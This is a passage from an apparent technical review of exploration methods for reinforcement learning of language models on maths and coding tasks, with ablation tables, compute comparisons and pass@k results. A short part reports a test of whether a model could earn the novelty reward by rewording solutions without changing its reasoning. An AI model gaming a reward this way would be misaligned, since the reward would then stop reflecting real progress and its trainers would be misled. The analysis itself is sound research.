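It is less clear that novelty caused them. In the label-free setting, the group removed one component at a time and measured pass@16 on AIME 2025:

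| Version | Trained on 500 MATH problems | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full EVOL-RL | 41.9 | 42.0 |
| Without the novelty reward | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| Without the entropy bonus | 34.3 | 27.8 |
| Without asymmetric clipping | 31.3 | 31.1 |

On this test, removing either of the other two components, neither of which measures novelty, did more harm than removing the novelty reward. On AIME 2024, after training on the MATH problems, removing the novelty reward did the most harm, lowering pass@16 from 43.2 to 27.0.

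The amount of computation wasn't fixed either. In the run on 500 MATH problems, EVOL-RL's average response grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens between steps 40 and 105, while TTRL's shrank from 524 to 488, leaving EVOL-RL's responses about four times as long. The model may have discovered longer reasoning through exploration, but longer reasoning also gives it more computation per attempt. Comparing the two methods at equal token counts would show how much of the gain remains.

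Giving novelty too much weight lowers accuracy. When the novelty weight was raised from 0.5 to 1.5, the highest-scoring minority response could score as much as the least novel majority response, and pass@1 on MATH fell from 79.8 to 59.6. With a weight of 2, it fell to 36.4, below the starting model's 67.4.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model could earn the reward by rewording solutions. They had another model rewrite 300 solutions without changing the reasoning. The rewritten versions had an average similarity of 0.83 to their originals, compared with 0.68 between different solutions to the same problem. They conclude that the measure depends more on reasoning than on wording. But rewording still lowers similarity about half as much as writing a separate solution does.

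The rescaling makes this problem worse. If all the majority responses use the same method and their raw novelty ranges only from 0.10 to 0.12, the algorithm stretches that range to 0 to 1. The response with the most unusual wording then gets a reward of 1 and the one with the least unusual wording gets 0.5, just as if their methods differed.

A small check on AIME 2024 suggests that some of the added variety is real. A large language model compared pairs of correct solutions and found different approaches in about 3 of 25 pairs before training and 11 of 51 afterwards, so most pairs still shared an approach.

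### Different models need different exploration

Exploration may also fail because it doesn't suit the model. The pass@16 results that Choraria and colleagues report for each model mostly fit the pattern described earlier, in which refinement helps post-trained models but not base models. There is one clear exception:

| Model | Independent samples | Restarts at uncertain tokens | Self-criticism |
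|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 90.0 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, instruct | 91.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with verifiers | 68.9 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 85.1 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, instruct | 68.0 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained with verifiers | 72.0 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron 3 30B, base | 92.8 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Nemotron 3 30B, post-trained | 49.9 | 64.4 | 69.4 |

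The OLMo base model gained from both kinds of refinement, so being a base model doesn't alone determine whether refinement helps. Base models gave the most varied responses in all three families, but much of that variety was in their wrong answers, which differed from one another more than their right answers did.

Refinement raised the OLMo instruct model from 68.0 to 81.5, still below the 85.1 that its base model reached with independent samples. The same holds for the other post-trained models, except the Qwen instruct model, which was already ahead of its base. Refinement therefore mostly recovered part of what the base model could already do. Some of the apparent loss from post-training comes from length limits, as the post-trained Nemotron model often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer.

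Choraria and colleagues also used restarts at uncertain tokens to generate training data for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training the base model on independent samples raised its accuracy on held-out problems from 10% to 27%, while training it on data from restarts raised accuracy only to 16%. For the post-trained model, accuracy rose from 37% to 61% with independent samples and 59% with restarts, so restarts had no advantage even there. They hadn't tuned the search for training and measured accuracy only on single attempts, so the result is stronger evidence against this particular search than against exploration in general.

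### Tree search and restarts

Gulcehre and colleagues had suggested tree search for ReST's Grow step. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) tried this in *ReST-MCTS* on mathematics and science problems with known answers, using a process reward model to guide the search. They trained the policy on solutions that reached the right answer, and trained the process reward model on which steps in the finished tree could lead to one. Over several rounds, this improved three language models more than Singh and colleagues' method did.

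However, the search was mainly meant to avoid solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. It changes both which solutions appear and how good their reasoning is, so a better final model doesn't show that the search found solutions plain sampling would have missed.

*ReST-RL* keeps the idea of returning to partial solutions but drops the tree when it trains the policy. Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, use tree search only afterwards, to train a value model that guides the finished policy's answers. Each round of policy training on programming problems works as follows:

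1. Sample several programs per problem and score each by the share of tests it passes.
2. Drop problems on which the scores hardly vary.
3. Take the best program for each remaining problem, provided its score is high enough, and cut it off after a randomly chosen line, favouring early lines.
4. Run GRPO on the original problems and on these beginnings, with the policy writing new endings.

Restarts can make a rare success much easier to repeat. If a program takes 20 steps and the policy gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Starting from the first ten correct steps, it succeeds about once in a thousand. The policy first has to write a program good enough to supply those starting steps, but that program doesn't have to pass every test, because the beginning of a half-working program can lead to the first one that works fully.

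After two rounds with Qwen3-8B, the average score on six programming benchmarks was 65.5 with restarts, 59.0 with GRPO and 59.7 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until it has enough problems with mixed results. The gain was smaller in a shorter comparison with the same number of updates. Scores on the APPS-500 benchmark were 18.0 with GRPO, 19.3 with only problem filtering, 19.0 with only restarts and 20.7 with both.

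Zhoubian and colleagues also measured computing time, including the time to sample the first programs. On Llama 3 8B, 10,000 steps took 219 hours with restarts and 260 hours with GRPO. Restarts improved the average score by 9% after 71 hours and by 12.3% at the end. GRPO took 207 hours to reach 9%, then fell to 7.8%. This experiment comes closest of all these to showing a higher final level with equal or less computing time. It doesn't show whether the starting model could already produce the extra successes given enough samples, because the main results give one score per benchmark and no pass@k curve.

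### When every response is wrong

Exploration matters most on problems where every response in the batch fails, and the methods treat that case very differently. The table shows what their formulas give when a verifier scores every response zero.

| Method | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| GRPO | None, because all the scores are equal |
| RepExp | Makes the most unusual responses more likely |
| Poly-EPO | None, because every set scores zero |
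| EVOL-RL's reward, with a verifier in place of the vote | Makes the most unusual responses more likely |
| ReST-RL | Drops the problem |

Poly-EPO and ReST-RL can therefore help with such a problem only through what the model learns from other problems. RepExp and EVOL-RL's reward push the model away from what it has just tried, but they don't indicate which unusual response is closer to a solution, and possible wrong responses far outnumber correct ones.

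None of these experiments shows whether exploration lets a model solve problems that the starting model cannot. Tuyls and colleagues found that RepExp's responses were less probable under the starting model than plain GRPO's, and took this as a sign of new behaviour. But a response can be improbable just because of its wording, and their pass@k curves stop at 256 attempts. A stricter test would give the starting model thousands of attempts at the problems that only the trained model solved. For their selection experiments, they had already sampled 6,400 responses from the starting model to each of the 5,000 MATH test problems.
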